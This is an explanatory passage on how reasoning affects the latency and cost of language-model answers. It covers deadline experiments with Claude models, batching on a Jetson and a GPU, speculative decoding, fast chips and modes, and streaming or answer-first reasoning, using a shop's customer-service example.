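In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) tested what happens when a late answer is useless. In a simulated laboratory, Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject a sample before a deadline, or the software rejected it automatically. Accepting a good sample earned a point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting earned nothing. The shop would be in a similar situation if its software passed a customer to an employee whenever the model took too long.

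With a 2.1-second deadline, 98.8% of direct answers arrived in time, but only 54.5% of answers with reasoning did. At that deadline, reasoning improved the result by 0.005 points per decision, compared with 0.123 points at a 60-second deadline. Haiku's median time was 0.88 seconds without reasoning and 2.06 seconds with it, so a company that looked only at the median would have expected reasoning to meet the deadline.

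The late answers were also the ones worth having. Barazandeh and colleagues collected answers to 1,200 new decisions and checked which would have met the 2.1-second deadline. With reasoning on, 45.25% of answers would have arrived in time. Those answers were worth 0.051 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late ones were worth 0.251 more. Multiplying the share on time by the average value of all answers would overestimate the benefit by

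*share on time × share late × (value of late answers − value of on-time answers)*

or 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.200 = 0.050 points. The predicted benefit is 0.073 points, but the actual benefit was only 0.023. Comparing similar decisions with one another removes about half of this error. Harder decisions may need more reasoning, so the experiment doesn't prove that the extra reasoning itself made the late answers valuable.

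Of the reasoning-mode answers that arrived in time, 96% contained no reasoning tokens, so a company with such a short deadline would mostly get direct answers even in reasoning mode. It could request a direct answer and a reasoning-mode answer at once and use the second only if it arrived in time. In this experiment, that cost 78% more than using reasoning mode alone, and a live test did not clearly show a benefit.

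Whether reasoning helps also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions in its fast mode, and Barazandeh and colleagues detected no gain from reasoning even without a deadline.

### Work that can wait

Processing many requests together makes better use of the hardware. Kubwimana and Huang had a small reasoning model work through a set of competition mathematics questions on the Jetson. The questions took 4,358 seconds one at a time and 398 seconds in batches of 30. Each answer was generated at about half the speed in batches, but only the total time matters for an overnight job. The cost of electricity and hardware fell from $0.30 to $0.03 per million tokens.

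When answers have a deadline, the same crowding can make nearly all the reasoned ones late. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor's total output tripled, but each reasoned answer slowed from 36 to 17 tokens per second, and the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Direct answers took 14.2 seconds instead of 2.6, but all of them still arrived in time. A company that runs its own models should therefore measure delays at its busiest hour and run document sorting and similar jobs at night.

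### Faster output and shorter reasoning

Speculative decoding speeds up writing by having a small model draft the next few tokens. The main model checks the whole draft in one pass, keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and adds one of its own. Suppose the draft has two tokens and the main model accepts each with 80% probability. One pass then produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² = 2.44 tokens on average instead of one, although drafting takes some time. The gain depends on how predictable the text is, which is one reason Artificial Analysis tests speed on varied prompts.

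Generating tokens faster doesn't reduce the delay enough if the reasoning is very long. Zhang and Qi ran Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B with two-token drafts that the models produced themselves. With reasoning on, the models ran at similar speeds, about 54 and 61 tokens per second. But Qwen3.5 used an average of 2,639 reasoning tokens per task and took a median of 52 seconds, while Qwen3.8 at medium effort used 348 and took 4.9 seconds. Qwen3.8 was also more accurate, at 96.5% compared with 92.6%.

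Specialised chips can raise the speed much further. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, initially for selected customers. OpenAI calls this up to 14 times the standard speed, but it is about seven times the speed that Artificial Analysis lists. If the time before reasoning begins stayed the same, Sol at maximum effort would start its answer after about 8.5 seconds instead of 46. That matches its current delay at high effort and is still slow for a phone call.

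The next table shows how many reasoning tokens fit before the water-bottle tool call at different speeds. It assumes an initial wait of half a second and 50 tokens for the call itself.

| Time limit | 10 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | Call doesn't fit | 100 | 1,075 |
| 5 s | Call doesn't fit | 400 | 3,325 |
| 30 s | 245 | 2,900 | 22,075 |

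The Jetson generates about ten tokens per second with an 8B model. Estimates based on this speed are upper limits, because speeds vary. On the busy server, a similar calculation from average speeds predicted that 11% of reasoned answers would arrive in time, but only 1.4% did.

Developers can also move the reasoning to a time when nobody is waiting. *StreamingThinker* (2025) describes a model that starts reasoning while the input is still arriving. If a caller talks for ten seconds, a model writing 100 tokens per second could produce 1,000 tokens of reasoning before the caller finishes, though it might have to revise them if the caller's last sentence changes the request. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) asks the model for the answer first and the justification afterwards. The answer arrives within 0.07 seconds of a direct answer, and the software can stop the model before it writes the justification.

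Some customers will pay for speed. Engineers at SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, valued a fast mode that made Claude Opus 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. In the water-bottle example, the same terms would save three seconds on a call with reasoning and raise its cost from $0.009 to $0.054. That makes sense only if the waiting person's time is worth more than $54 an hour, which may be true of an engineer but not of the shop's customers, whose time is valued at $12 an hour.
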